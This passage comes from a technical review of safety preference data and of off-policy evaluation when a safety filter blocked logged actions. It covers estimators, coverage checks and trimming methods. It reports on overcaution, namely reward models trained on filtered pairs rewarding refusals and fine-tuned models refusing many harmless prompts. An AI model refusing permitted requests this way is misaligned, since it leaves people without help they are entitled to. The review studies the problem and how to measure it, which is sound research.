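| Unsafe winner, safe loser | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Filtering is understandable, given that one HH-RLHF pair ranks "Sure, what's your question?" above a refusal to give out a senator's home address. But by Kumar and colleagues' own figures, an unsafe response beat a safe one in only about 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, so they go too far in calling that dataset's safety labels effectively inverted. In most of the discarded pairs, both responses were unsafe and the label recorded which was less harmful. The filter removed nearly all the evidence about degrees of harm, and from HH-RLHF it removed the evidence about which safe answers raters prefer.

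The remaining pairs can't separate safety from anything that always goes with it. Suppose every winner is a refusal, and the score is

score = u × refusal + v × harm

A refusal then beats an unsafe answer by u − v points, and the data contain no other kind of comparison. A model with u = 6 and v = 0 fits exactly as well as one with u = 0 and v = −6, but they disagree about everything else:

| Comparison | u = 6, v = 0 | u = 0, v = −6 |
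|---|---|---|
| Refusal beats unsafe answer (in the data) | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Refusal beats safe answer | 99.8% | 50% |
| Safe answer beats unsafe answer | 50% | 99.8% |

The first reward model gives high scores to refusals, while the second gives low scores to harm. A language model trained with the first would also refuse harmless requests. Real data causes a milder form of the same problem when any wording or tone is common among the winning responses and rare among the losing ones, even though the winners are not all refusals.

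The data also don't determine the size of the safety penalty. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) restates a 1957 result that finite best-fitting scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. An unsafe response never wins in the kept pairs, so widening the gap between safe and unsafe scores always improves the fit, and the final gap depends on when training stops. Kumar and colleagues report that their training method widened the gap to about 2.5 times the usual size and interpret this as greater confidence, but with such data the gap does not measure how strongly raters prefer safety.

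### Tests of over-refusal

Kumar and colleagues' own results are evidence against the worst case. They trained language models with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, and tested them on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe. On average, the models refused between 0 and 1.6% of these prompts, with both ordinary DPO and the new method. One explanation is that the starting models already answered harmless requests, and DPO penalizes large departures from the starting model. Where the pairs didn't show how to respond, the models may have kept their old behavior, which was good in this case.

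Lyu and Rahmani (2026) got a very different result in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. Their system gives each response one of five verdicts, from helpful compliance down to harmful compliance, and creates a preference label only if two responses get different verdicts. After DPO on 465 pairs, the model refused 85% of toxic prompts but also 41% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. The prompts came from a different and deliberately hard benchmark, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the missing comparisons. Their rules also allow a helpful answer to beat an unjustified refusal, a comparison that Kumar and colleagues' filter would exclude because both responses are safe. The two studies suggest that over-refusal depends heavily on the starting model, the training pairs and the test.

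Other work from 2026 supports the idea that models learn surface cues instead of harm, though it concerns safety training in general and not this filter:

- *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless wording that appears in harmful training prompts. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to such wording than the ones they answered.
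- *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked a small model during fine-tuning. Its tendency to refuse rose early even for harmless prompts, and the paper attributes this to training on toxic prompts spilling over to prompts that look similar.
- *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusal itself from the explanation that follows it, and finds that the refusal statement is a significant cause of false refusals.

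Classifiers used as safety filters can learn a similar shortcut. None of the 10,651 refusals in the training set WildGuardMix is labeled harmful, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers trained on this set tend to take refusal wording as a sign of safety.

A developer who wants clean safety data could keep the discarded pairs and label them by type. Pairs with two safe responses would help separate u from v, since some compare a refusal with a safe answer. Pairs with two unsafe responses would show which kinds of harm raters mind most. Only the pairs in which an unsafe response won, about 1% of the total, directly contradict the aim of the training.

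### Tests on unsafe responses

Models also seem to respond less safely to types of harm that are rare in their training data. Kumar and colleagues sorted prompts into categories, and the categories that each had less than 5% of the training data together made up 39% of the test prompts. After ordinary DPO, models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of the test prompts in these rare categories and 16.5% of the others. Kumar and colleagues' method, which presents preference pairs from easy to hard, reduced the rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. So a model can extend what it learned about one type of harm to another, and the training method makes a large difference. However, the rare categories may simply be harder. Every category also had some training examples, so a filter that blocks a category completely would be a harder test.

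A reward model trained on filtered data needs a test set that contains unsafe responses. The safety part of *RewardBench 2* (2025) checks whether a reward model favors compliance or refusal where each is appropriate, and its scoring rules allow for partial refusals. *Reward Auditor* (2025) used this and another benchmark to test how reliable reward models remain when the text changes in realistic ways, and found high risks on safety in nearly all of them. The results don't show how much of this weakness comes from missing unsafe responses in the training data. A public benchmark also only partly tests for the effects of a particular filter, because the responses it blocked may differ from those in the benchmark.

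The judge that labels responses as safe also needs checking. Kumar and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with those of human annotators on 200 responses. GPT-4o-mini labeled 100 of them safe, but the humans judged 13 of those unsafe. If it made similar mistakes on the training pairs, some of the preferred responses it labeled safe were unsafe.

### Harmful text in pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so removing harmful text from pretraining might weaken its ability to recognise harm, but the evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models were only slightly worse at telling medical text from other text, and the gap shrank as models grew. After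 training to refuse medical questions, models that had lost individual medical tokens refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Models that had lost whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that an unfamiliar subject is easy to notice but toxicity is harder to recognise because it uses familiar words, and they cite two earlier studies in which models that had seen less toxic text were worse at identifying it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that pretraining on only the safest text raised the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 43.8%, while a mix that added rewritten unsafe text, refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. However,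 they measured whether models complied after further training on mathematics, not whether they recognised harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) shows that these two abilities can be separated, since deleting the weights behind harmful answers from trained models left their ability to detect and explain harm largely intact. Even a reward model that identified every unsafe answer could still score those answers above refusals if its v were 0.

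## Testing whether the log covers the policy in question

An analyst can usually measure how much a policy relies on blocked actions before estimating the policy's value, and can do so without knowing the outcomes of those actions. Some checks need the old filter, others need recorded propensities, and the weakest need only contexts and actions. It makes sense to start with the most direct check the data allow.

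### Running the policy's proposals through the filter

If the operator kept the filter, the analyst can run the target policy on contexts from the log and count how many of its proposed actions the filter blocks. On 1,000 requests, policy A would propose about 100 answers to sensitive requests. The filter would block them all, so the blocked share would be 10%, give or take a percentage point. This *filter replay* uses no rewards or propensities, and it produces a list of blocked proposals to read.

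Replay has to use the filter version and inputs from the time of the log. If the filter's decisions involve chance, it may block a proposal on one run and allow it on another, so the analyst should replay each proposal several times. The analyst can replay proposals through a vendor's filter without knowing its rule, as long as the filter still accepts queries and the vendor hasn't changed it.

The blocked share is only a minimum for the unsupported share, because the old system may never have proposed some actions that the filter would have allowed, like the permitted but unused tools in Li's experiments. Replay counts these actions as covered. Replay also depends on the log having the right mix of contexts. If a team has deleted all sensitive conversations, A will pass replay and every other check in this section, and only a count of the deleted records would reveal the problem.

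### The mean importance weight

With correct propensities, the importance weights themselves reveal the unsupported share. As in the proof of the IPS bias, π₀ cancels, so each supported action adds π to the average weight and an unsupported one adds nothing. Sachdeva and colleagues state the result as a theorem:

expected mean weight + unsupported share = 1

For A, the mean weight is 0.72 × 1.11 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90, which gives the correct unsupported share of 0.1. In a log of 1,000 records with exactly this mix, the standard error is

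√[(0.939 − 0.90²) / 1,000] = 0.011

where 0.939 is the average squared weight. The mean is almost nine standard errors below 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Policy B's mean weight is 1.00, as it should be.

This check requires only the propensity of each executed action, and it also counts actions the old system never proposed. If the filter blocks 10% of proposals in replay and the mean weight is 0.85, about 5% of the policy's choices are probably actions that the filter allowed but the old system never took.

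The analyst must compute the mean weight before any clipping or normalising. Clipping can push it below 1 even when nothing is missing from the log, and self-normalised weights average 1 by construction. The analyst should also use contexts that were not in the target policy's training data. London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, point out that a policy can learn to imitate the logging policy on its training examples. The weights on those examples are then all close to 1, whatever the policy would do with new requests.

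The mean weight can be low even when the missing actions were possible. Suppose again that one sensitive request in a thousand gets an answer at random. The expected mean weight for A is then 1, but about 82% of logs with 1,000 records contain no such answer, and their mean weight will be close to 0.90. A low mean is still a useful warning, since those logs have no evidence about q, but in this case a longer log would help.

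Sachdeva and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the estimated share, but it is very conservative. It requires about 74,000 records here to guarantee an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. The formula uses only the smallest propensity in the log, 0.1, so it allows for weights of up to 10, while A's largest weight is 1.11. The ordinary standard error is more practical, provided no single record has a very large weight.

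### Why the effective sample size looks healthy

Many analysts look at the *effective sample size* (ESS) instead:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

*Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026) traces the effective sample size (ESS) to survey statistics, where it compares the precision of a complicated sample with that of a simple random one. The ESS equals the number of records when all weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one record has nearly all the weight. For A it is 900² / 939 = 863, or 86% of the 1,000 records. Most people would consider that good, even though the log has no data on a tenth of the policy's choices.

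The next table shows how A's weights change as the filter becomes stricter. It assumes 10,000 records with the average mix of requests and actions.

| Sensitive requests that get an answer | Mean weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 9,180 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.00 | 6,920 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.00 | 1,680 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 200 |
| None | 0.90 | 8,630 |

As answers become rarer, each one gets a larger weight, so the sum of squared weights grows and the ESS falls. Once there are no answers left, the large weights are gone too, and the ESS recovers. The ESS measures how unevenly the weight is spread over the records that exist, so it is a good test for rare actions but cannot detect absent ones. *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Porter, 2011) describes the same effect in medical data: as the number of treated patients in a group goes from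 few to none, the variance can fall while the bias rises rapidly.

Hofstede describes an extreme case in which treated and untreated patients have nothing in common. Every patient's propensity for the treatment actually received is then 1, so every weight is 1 and the ESS can equal the full sample size, even though the treatment effect cannot be identified. In simulations with 500 patients, Hofstede gradually moved the two groups apart. The ESS correctly fell at first, but one version of it then rose again and ended at 100% of the sample size.

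Hofstede calls this a minor weakness because such severe violations are obvious from the propensities. It is more serious when a safety filter has blocked actions, because 90% of A's choices have good support and the remaining weights look normal. The one clue is that another version of the formula in the thesis, n² / Σw², gives 1,065 for A. That is more than the number of records, which can't happen when the weights average 1.

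### When the propensities are wrong

The mean-weight check can pass by accident if the log contains the wrong propensities. Suppose the assistant proposes to answer half of the sensitive requests, the filter turns those answers into refusals, and the log records the probabilities from before the filter. Refusals to sensitive requests then have a logged propensity of 0.5 instead of 1. This doubles A's weight on them from 0.5 to 1, which exactly makes up for the weight missing from the blocked answers, so the check passes.

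London and Joachims designed their tests partly for this situation, which they consider all too common in practice. Their examples are music recommenders whose "guardrails" reject some of the model's selections without correcting the logged propensities. They compute the mean weight for a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and for policies that always pick the same action. In the running example:

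| Policy used for the test | Mean weight, correct propensities | Mean weight, propensities from before the filter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Uniformly random | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Always answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always decline | 1.00 | 1.20 |

With the wrong propensities, A and the random policy pass the test. The policies that always pick one action fail in opposite directions, and the random policy averages them, so the errors cancel. Although A passes, the IPS estimate of its value would be 0.74, because IPS counts the filter's refusals as though they were also evidence about answers.

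In simulations with ten actions and 100,000 records, both kinds of test almost always detected when the rarest action was unavailable in at least 10% of cases. Testing every action separately is more sensitive but causes more false alarms. With ten actions and 99% confidence intervals, roughly one sound log in ten would fail at least one test. A log that fails can still be good enough for some evaluations. The log in the running example fails the test for always answering but is good enough for evaluating B.

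If nobody recorded the propensities, the analyst has to estimate them, and the estimates can hide a gap in coverage. In the example, 72% of requests got an answer. If the analyst uses this figure as the propensity of answering for every request, policy C, which answers everything, gets a mean weight of 0.72 / 0.72 = 1, even though 20% of its choices have no support in the log.

A finer model doesn't help if the log lacks something the filter used. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that when analysts estimate propensities by counting actions in the same log, the expected mean weight is 1 for any target policy, even if an unrecorded factor influenced the actions. In the earlier example, where the filter blocks answers only for accounts with a past violation, counting gives a propensity of 0.5 and a mean weight of 1 for A. The true propensities,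 which depend on the account history, would give a mean weight of 0.9.

### Looking at each kind of context

The mean-weight identity also holds within any group of contexts, so computing the mean for each group helps locate a gap. A's mean weight is 1.00 on routine requests and 0.50 on sensitive ones, so half of A's choices on sensitive requests lack data. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the overall mean, and splitting the log by topic, language, account type and month will reveal some of them.

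Another option is to plot, for each kind of context, the propensities of the actions that the *target policy* would take. Plotting those of the executed actions instead can hide gaps in coverage, because an action that ran must have had some chance of running. In the example, the executed actions have propensities of 0.9, 0.1 and 1.0, none of them close to zero. Plotting the target policy's actions requires the full set of probabilities in each context, and many logs contain only the executed action's.

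A smooth propensity model can assign a small positive probability to an action that the filter always blocks, so it helps to also count how often the action appears in the log. If none of 200 sensitive requests got an answer, the 95% upper limit for the propensity to answer is about 1.5%, but only the filter's rule can show whether it is zero.

Porter recommends checking for propensities near zero as a general warning with any estimator, but notes that this doesn't measure the resulting bias. If a policy takes a poorly covered action in 10% of cases, the estimate of its value could lose little accuracy when the reward is easy to predict. The estimate could also miss a disaster caused by a policy that takes such an action in only 1% of cases.

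### Methods from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have the same problem, but they have no filter to replay and can't rerun doctors' decisions. Hofstede says their most common check is to report the mean of the rescaled weights, which should be close to 1. They have also developed methods that search for gaps in coverage or estimate the bias.

**Tree searches** look for subgroups in which one treatment is missing or nearly so. The PoRT algorithm, from *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026), fits a regression tree to each background variable, then to each pair of the remaining variables, then to larger sets up to a chosen limit. Each tree splits the data into groups with similar treatment rates. PoRT reports any group whose rate is below a chosen bound, unless the group is too small. In the running example, the first split on request type would produce a group of 200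 sensitive requests with an answer rate of 0%.

*Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) compares its own method with PositiviTree, which fits one classification tree to predict the treatment. The main advantage of trees is that they describe a gap in words, such as "sensitive requests from new accounts". *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) argues that detecting a violation is of limited use without such a description, because the analyst can't tell which questions the study can't answer or where new experiments are needed.

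The settings matter a good deal. If a filter blocks only requests that meet four conditions at once, a search limited to three variables may find only groups in which half of the requests still get answers, and so flag none of them. Raising the limit quickly increases the number of trees needed. With 62 background variables, as in the New Zealand study of religious attendance, a search of up to three variables at a time could already require 39,773 trees, and some of the groups it found would be due to chance.

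PoRT ignores very small groups because a model that extrapolates over them may do little harm. This reasoning is weaker for filtered data, because a group with 1% of the records could account for most of the target policy's risky choices, and its outcomes may be very different from those of similar groups. A group's share of the target policy's choices is a better measure of its importance than its share of the log.

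**The parametric bootstrap**, which Hofstede credits to Petersen and colleagues, estimates how much bias poor overlap causes in a particular estimator. The analyst fits a propensity model and a reward regression to the log, then uses them to simulate many artificial logs. The policy's true value is known in the simulation, so the analyst can apply the estimator to each artificial log and compare the average estimate with that value.

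If the regression predicts a reward of 0.8 for answering a sensitive request, A's true value in the simulated world is 0.69 + 0.08 = 0.77. IPS gives 0.69 on average, so the estimated bias is −0.08. If the regression predicted 0.5 instead, the estimated bias would be −0.05.

Porter describes the method as a "red flag" whose estimates of bias are optimistic, and they can be extremely optimistic for blocked actions. The simulation treats the regression's estimate of q as the truth, so the direct method has no bias there if it uses the same kind of regression. If the propensity model gives blocked answers a 1% chance, some of them will appear in the simulated logs, and IPS will look noisy but unbiased. A large estimated bias is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a small one is little reassurance if the filter blocks an action every time.

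### Contexts with many features

All the checks that compare similar contexts get harder as the number of recorded features grows. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) explains that recording more features makes it less likely that an unrecorded one influenced both the action and the reward, but also makes the action easier to predict, until some groups of similar contexts have only one possible action.

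The paper studies *strict overlap* with two actions, meaning that every propensity lies between some η and 1 − η. Many common estimators need this condition for their guarantees. If it holds, the average contexts of the two groups can't be very different. Suppose η is 0.1, each action occurs half of the time, and the features are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The average difference between the groups' means, taken over p features, is then at most

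2.67 / √p

With 100 features the limit is 0.27 standard deviations, and with 10,000 it is 0.027. If answered and refused requests differ by more than the limit across thousands of independent features, strict overlap with η = 0.1 is false. Real features of a text are correlated, which loosens the limit, but refused requests are still unlikely to resemble answered ones so closely.

Another result in the paper leads to a simple test. Under strict overlap, no classifier can predict the action from the context with an accuracy above 1 − η. In the running example, guessing "answered" for routine requests and "declined" for sensitive ones is right 92% of the time, so η can't exceed 0.08. (It is in fact zero. High accuracy can rule out good overlap, but lower accuracy doesn't establish it.)

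D'Amour and colleagues also note that if the action depends on the context only through some summary, overlap in the summary is enough. An analyst with filtered data may know such a summary, because the filter acts on a score and the log records the system's own probabilities. The analyst can then compare requests that match on filter score and on the probability of a proposed answer, rather than on ten thousand features. Scores that the filter always blocks still lack overlap, but the number of features no longer adds doubt about the rest. Likewise, if the system deliberately gives every allowed action at least a 1% chance, those actions have overlap however long the context is.

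### Policies that take many steps

If A's 10% gap applied independently at each step of a conversation, 35% of ten-step runs would stay within the log's coverage. A run's importance weight is the product of its steps' weights, so the mean weight would also be 0.35, and 1,000 runs would be enough to detect the shortfall from 1.

The check stops working for longer runs. A and B both answer every routine request, so any run in which a routine request was declined has zero weight under both policies. This happens in 8% of steps, so only about one in 4,000 runs of 100 steps has no declined routine request. Most logs of 1,000 such runs would therefore give both policies a mean weight of exactly 0, although B has full support and A doesn't.

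The analyst can instead apply the checks to single steps, but these measure coverage only in situations the old policy reached, and the new policy may reach others. If the operator is willing to run the new policy behind the old filter, a better measure is the share of runs in which the filter intervenes at least once. The policy acts exactly as it would without the filter until the first intervention, so this share equals the share of unfiltered runs in which the policy would attempt an action the filter blocks. Later interventions in the same run are harder to interpret because the first one changes what follows.

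For treatments that doctors decide on repeatedly, *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* recommends comparing the treatment groups before and after weighting, using the bootstrap to measure uncertainty in the weights, and repeating the analysis under other assumptions.

### What to report

Readers of an evaluation can seldom run these checks themselves, so they depend on what it reports. In *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, the review of intensive-care studies, 11 of the 20 studies that checked for violations never mentioned the assumption they were checking. Studies that used reinforcement learning generally omitted their causal assumptions more often than studies that used *G methods*, a family of techniques from epidemiology.

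A report on policy A could fit the essentials into a short table:

| Item | Policy A |
|---|---|
| How the policy will run | Without the filter |
| Filter during logging | One version throughout, still available for replay |
| Source of propensities | Recorded by the system, after filtering |
| Deleted records | None |
| Proposals blocked in replay | 10% |
| Mean weight | 0.90 (standard error 0.011) |
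| Location of the gap | Answers to sensitive requests (mean weight 0.50, against 1.00 for routine requests) |
| Effective sample size | 863 of 1,000 |
| Part of the value that the log supports | 0.69 |
| Part that it does not | 0.1 × the unknown reward for answering sensitive requests |
| Reward that the estimator assumes for that part | 0 with IPS, 0.767 with self-normalised weights |

The result can depend on the first row. If A will run behind the same filter, it acts like B, so its unsupported share is zero and the log supports a value of 0.74. If A will run without the filter, the last two rows show how much any single figure for A would depend on the choice of estimator. If the analyst then drops some contexts or actions to restore overlap, the report should also give the threshold and the share of the policy's choices removed.

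## Narrowing the question by trimming, reweighting or restricting the policy

When a log doesn't cover a policy, an analyst can switch to a narrower question that the log does cover. Most of the methods below change the *estimand*, which is the quantity the analyst sets out to estimate. The table applies the methods to policy A, which answers half of the sensitive requests, and policy B, which declines them all.

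| Method | Estimand | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Value over all requests | 0.69 + 0.1q | 0.74 |
| Trimming | Value over requests where answering and declining were both reasonably common | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Overlap weights | Value over requests, with more weight where the old system's choice was more even | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Weight clipping | Value over all requests, with some bias | 0.69 | 0.74 |
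| Odds multiplication | Value of the old system if it were more inclined to answer | – | 0.74 (as a limit) |
| Action restriction | Value of the policy after removing its unsupported actions | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Policy restriction, 5% limit | Value of policies that rarely take unsupported actions | Excluded | 0.74 |

### Trimming

Trimming drops the contexts in which one of the actions was too rare. The best-known rule for comparing two actions, from *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009), is to discard every case in which either action's propensity is below 0.1. The estimand becomes the average effect of one action relative to the other among the remaining cases.

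The rule comes from a calculation about precision, which a longer working paper, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), sets out. Let e be the propensity of one of the actions. If outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, a case adds to the variance in proportion to

k = 1 / (e · (1 − e))

If e is the probability that the action is taken in a given case, then k = 1/(e(1 − e)) is 4 when e is 0.5, 11 when e is 0.1 and 101 when e is 0.01. Dropping cases with a large k removes noise but also shrinks the sample, so the variance of the estimate is proportional to the average k of the kept cases divided by the share kept. Suppose half of the cases have e = 0.5 and half have e = 0.02. This ratio is 27.5 if all cases are kept and 4 / 0.5 = 8 if only the first half are, so dropping half of the data cuts the variance by 71%.

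The best rule keeps a case if its k is at most twice the average k of the kept cases. The exact cutoff depends on how the propensities are spread, but across the range of distributions Crump and colleagues tried, a cutoff of 0.1 never gave a variance more than 4% above the best possible. A cutoff of 0.01 could give a considerably higher variance. So 0.1 is a good approximation for precision, but it is chosen without regard to how much the discarded cases matter.

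In the running example, any cutoff drops the sensitive requests. The routine ones have a propensity of exactly 0.9 for answering, so they only just survive. If chance raised the answered share to 90.3% in a particular log, an analyst who estimated the propensities from that log would discard the routine requests too and have nothing left. (The best rule would keep them, because they all have the same k.)

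A fair comparison after trimming has to use the same contexts for both policies. A and B treat routine requests identically, so both score 0.8 when only those requests are kept. If an analyst trimmed for each policy separately, dropping only the contexts where that policy relies on unsupported actions, B would keep all its contexts because the log supports everything it does. A would then score 0.8 and B 0.74, and A would look better only because B's average still includes the sensitive requests.

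Trimming can remove most of a dataset. *Moving the Goalposts* uses well-known data on a job-training programme, which compare 185 trainees with 2,490 people from a national survey. The trainees had earned about $1,500 in the year before the programme, and the survey group about $19,000. The best cutoff leaves 312 of the 2,675 people. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) keeps 11–16% of the people in the same data and concludes that trimming narrows the question without recovering the original effect.

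### Overlap weights

Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, object that trimmed results can be sensitive to the cutoff. Their *overlap weights* avoid a cutoff by giving each case the probability of the action it did not get:

weight = 1 − e(x) for cases that got the action, and e(x) for cases that did not

A context then counts in proportion to e(x) · (1 − e(x)), which is largest when the two actions were equally likely and zero when one was impossible. No weight exceeds 1, and if outcomes are equally noisy, no other weighting in the same family has a lower variance in large samples. This weighting estimates the average treatment effect for the *overlap population* (ATO).

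In the example, answered routine requests get a weight of 0.1 and declined ones get 0.9. These groups make up 72% and 8% of the log, so each has a total weight of 0.072. Sensitive requests get a weight of 0. The estimated effect of answering is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and A and B again tie at 0.8.

Now suppose that one sensitive request in a thousand, chosen at random, gets an answer. Overlap weights now include sensitive requests, but reduce their share of the population from 20% to 0.28%. If answering them earns nothing, A is actually worse than B by 0.05, but the weighted comparison shows a difference of only 0.0007.

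Crump and colleagues derived the same weights in 2006 but regarded the resulting population as a statistical convenience. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky argue that it is often the population of interest, because it consists of the kinds of patients who currently get each treatment in substantial numbers. A doctor may well want to know which treatment works better for such patients. When a safety filter blocks actions, however, the overlap population consists of requests on which the filter left the system a choice, so it is a poor population for judging the filter.

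### Clipping

Weight clipping keeps the original estimand and accepts some bias in exchange for a lower variance. For a cap U on the importance weight w, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023), in *Double Clipping*, derive the bias:

bias = average over x of [ Σ_{a: w > U} π(a | x) · (U/w − 1) · r(x, a) ]

Only actions whose weight w exceeds the cap U contribute to the bias from clipping. For these actions, U/w − 1 is negative, so clipping biases the estimate downward if no reward is negative.

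The next table shows A's estimate from a log of 10,000 requests with the same rare answers, rewards of 0 or 1, and q = 0.5. Each rare answer has a weight of 500 before clipping.

| Cap | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 250 | −0.025 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| 100 | −0.040 | 0.011 | 0.042 |
| 10 | −0.049 | 0.005 | 0.049 |

A cap of 250 does best of these, but an analyst would need to know q to work that out. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) picks the cap that minimises an estimate of the mean squared error, and its upper bound on the bias grows with the share of records above the cap. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) shrinks the weights in a doubly robust estimator on a similar principle, and both methods still need overlap.

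If rewards are never negative, clipping biases estimates downward, so policy A is better than policy B when A's clipped estimate exceeds B's true value by more than sampling error can explain. With penalties, the bias is upward and a bad policy can look good. Lichtenberg and colleagues also propose raising very small weights to offset the bias. This reduced the overall error in a simulation with eight actions and 300 records, but they have no procedure for choosing the upper and lower limits on the weights, and the resulting estimate may be too high or too low.

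### Multiplying the odds

Instead of asking what would happen if everyone got an action, an analyst can ask what would happen if the action became somewhat more likely. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, multiplies the odds of the action by a number δ, so that a propensity e becomes

δe / (δe + 1 − e)

With δ = 1.5, a propensity of 50% becomes 60%, and 5% becomes 7.3%. Propensities of zero and one don't change. The method therefore doesn't require overlap, but it still requires that nothing outside the log influenced both the action and the outcome.

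| δ | Routine requests answered | Sensitive requests answered | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the old system) | 90% | 0% | 0.692 |
| 2 | 94.7% | 0% | 0.715 |
| 10 | 98.9% | 0% | 0.735 |
| Towards infinity | 100% | 0% | 0.74 |

Unlike trimming, this method keeps the sensitive requests in the average, with the reward for declining them. As δ grows, the policy approaches one that answers whenever an answer was possible, which is B, but no value of δ leads to A.

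The method also handles rare actions well, because every importance weight lies between 1/δ and δ. If one sensitive request in a thousand gets an answer, setting δ = 10 raises the rate to about 1%, and no record has a weight above 10. Estimating A's value from the same log requires weights of 500. An operator considering loosening such a filter slightly could learn something from the estimate, though the log may still contain very few answers.

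The advantage grows with repeated decisions. Kennedy calculates that a trial with ten yes-or-no treatment decisions, each made at random, would need nearly 12,000 patients to have less than a 1% chance of missing at least one possible sequence of decisions. The effect of multiplying the odds is still a single curve, however many decisions there are. In *Incremental causal effects*, Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) also consider the method especially useful over many time points, where overlap is more likely to fail. The drawback is that the new policy depends on what the old system did. Kennedy calls such effects "more descriptive than prescriptive" because they describe a gradual change but rarely identify the best policy.

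### Restricting the actions

*Action restriction* changes the policy itself. It sets the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescales the rest, as a masking filter does:

new π(a | x) = π(a | x) / (1 − total probability of unsupported actions), for supported a

Removing A's answers to sensitive requests turns it into B, which has a value of 0.74. B is a policy that someone could run, whereas the trimmed score of 0.8 is not the value of any policy over all requests. But it would be wrong to report 0.74 as the value of A.

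The formula fails for policy C, which answers every request, because C has no supported action left on sensitive requests and the formula divides zero by zero. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), which concerns life support for children, uses a rule that avoids this. Actions with too few records keep the probability that clinicians gave them, and the best of the other actions gets all the remaining probability. If every action has too few records, the policy matches the clinicians'. In the running example, this rule also produces B.

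A penalty for moving away from the old policy can have the same effect, depending on how it measures the difference between the policies. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) compares two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The *reverse* version averages log(π/π₀) over the new policy's choices. For A on sensitive requests it is infinite, because A answers half the time and the old policy never did. The *forward* version averages log(π₀/π) over the old policy's choices and is only log 2, or 0.69. So only the reverse penalty rules out blocked actions, and it does so only if π₀ includes the filter. If π₀ is the unfiltered model, blocked answers have a positive probability under it and the penalty stays finite.

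Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a restricted policy can never choose a good action that lacks support, even if many similar actions did well in similar contexts. It also has to compute the old policy's probabilities whenever it runs. After several rounds of training, each on data from the previous policy, that could mean running every earlier policy for each request.

### Restricting the policies

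Sachdeva and colleagues prefer *policy restriction*, which considers only policies that take unsupported actions at most a fraction κ of the time. In the running example, a limit of 5% excludes A and C but allows a policy that answers a quarter of the sensitive requests. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the IPS estimate of a policy's value can then be off by at most 0.05, apart from sampling error.

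The learning program can apply this limit using only the logged propensities, by keeping the mean importance weight above roughly 1 − κ. In practice, this amounts to adding a constant to every reward before maximising the IPS estimate, then checking the unsupported share of the resulting policy. The position of zero on the reward scale, which biases an ordinary IPS estimate, is used here to control risk. With rewards on the scale from −1 to 0, the search picks C. If 0.6 is added to every reward, declining a sensitive request earns 0.1 instead of −0.5. This is more than the 0 that IPS gives a blocked answer, so the search picks B.

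The limit applies only to the average over all contexts, so a policy with a 5% limit could use its whole allowance to answer every one of the most dangerous 5% of requests. Liu and colleagues' rule prevents this by allowing only actions that the log contains for similar states. For a safety filter, a separate limit for each kind of request seems wiser than one overall limit.

Someone must also choose the constant. If there is no agreed limit on risk, Sachdeva and colleagues suggest a method called MinSup, which assumes that unsupported actions earn about as much as the rarest supported ones. That is reasonable when the old system chose worse actions less often. In the running example, however, declining is the rarest supported action for both kinds of request. A policy of always declining is worth 0.26, so MinSup's estimate for A is 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.716, which puts A below B. This ranking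 assumes that answering a sensitive request is about as good as declining an average request, and the log contains no evidence for that.

### Tests on images and credit-card data

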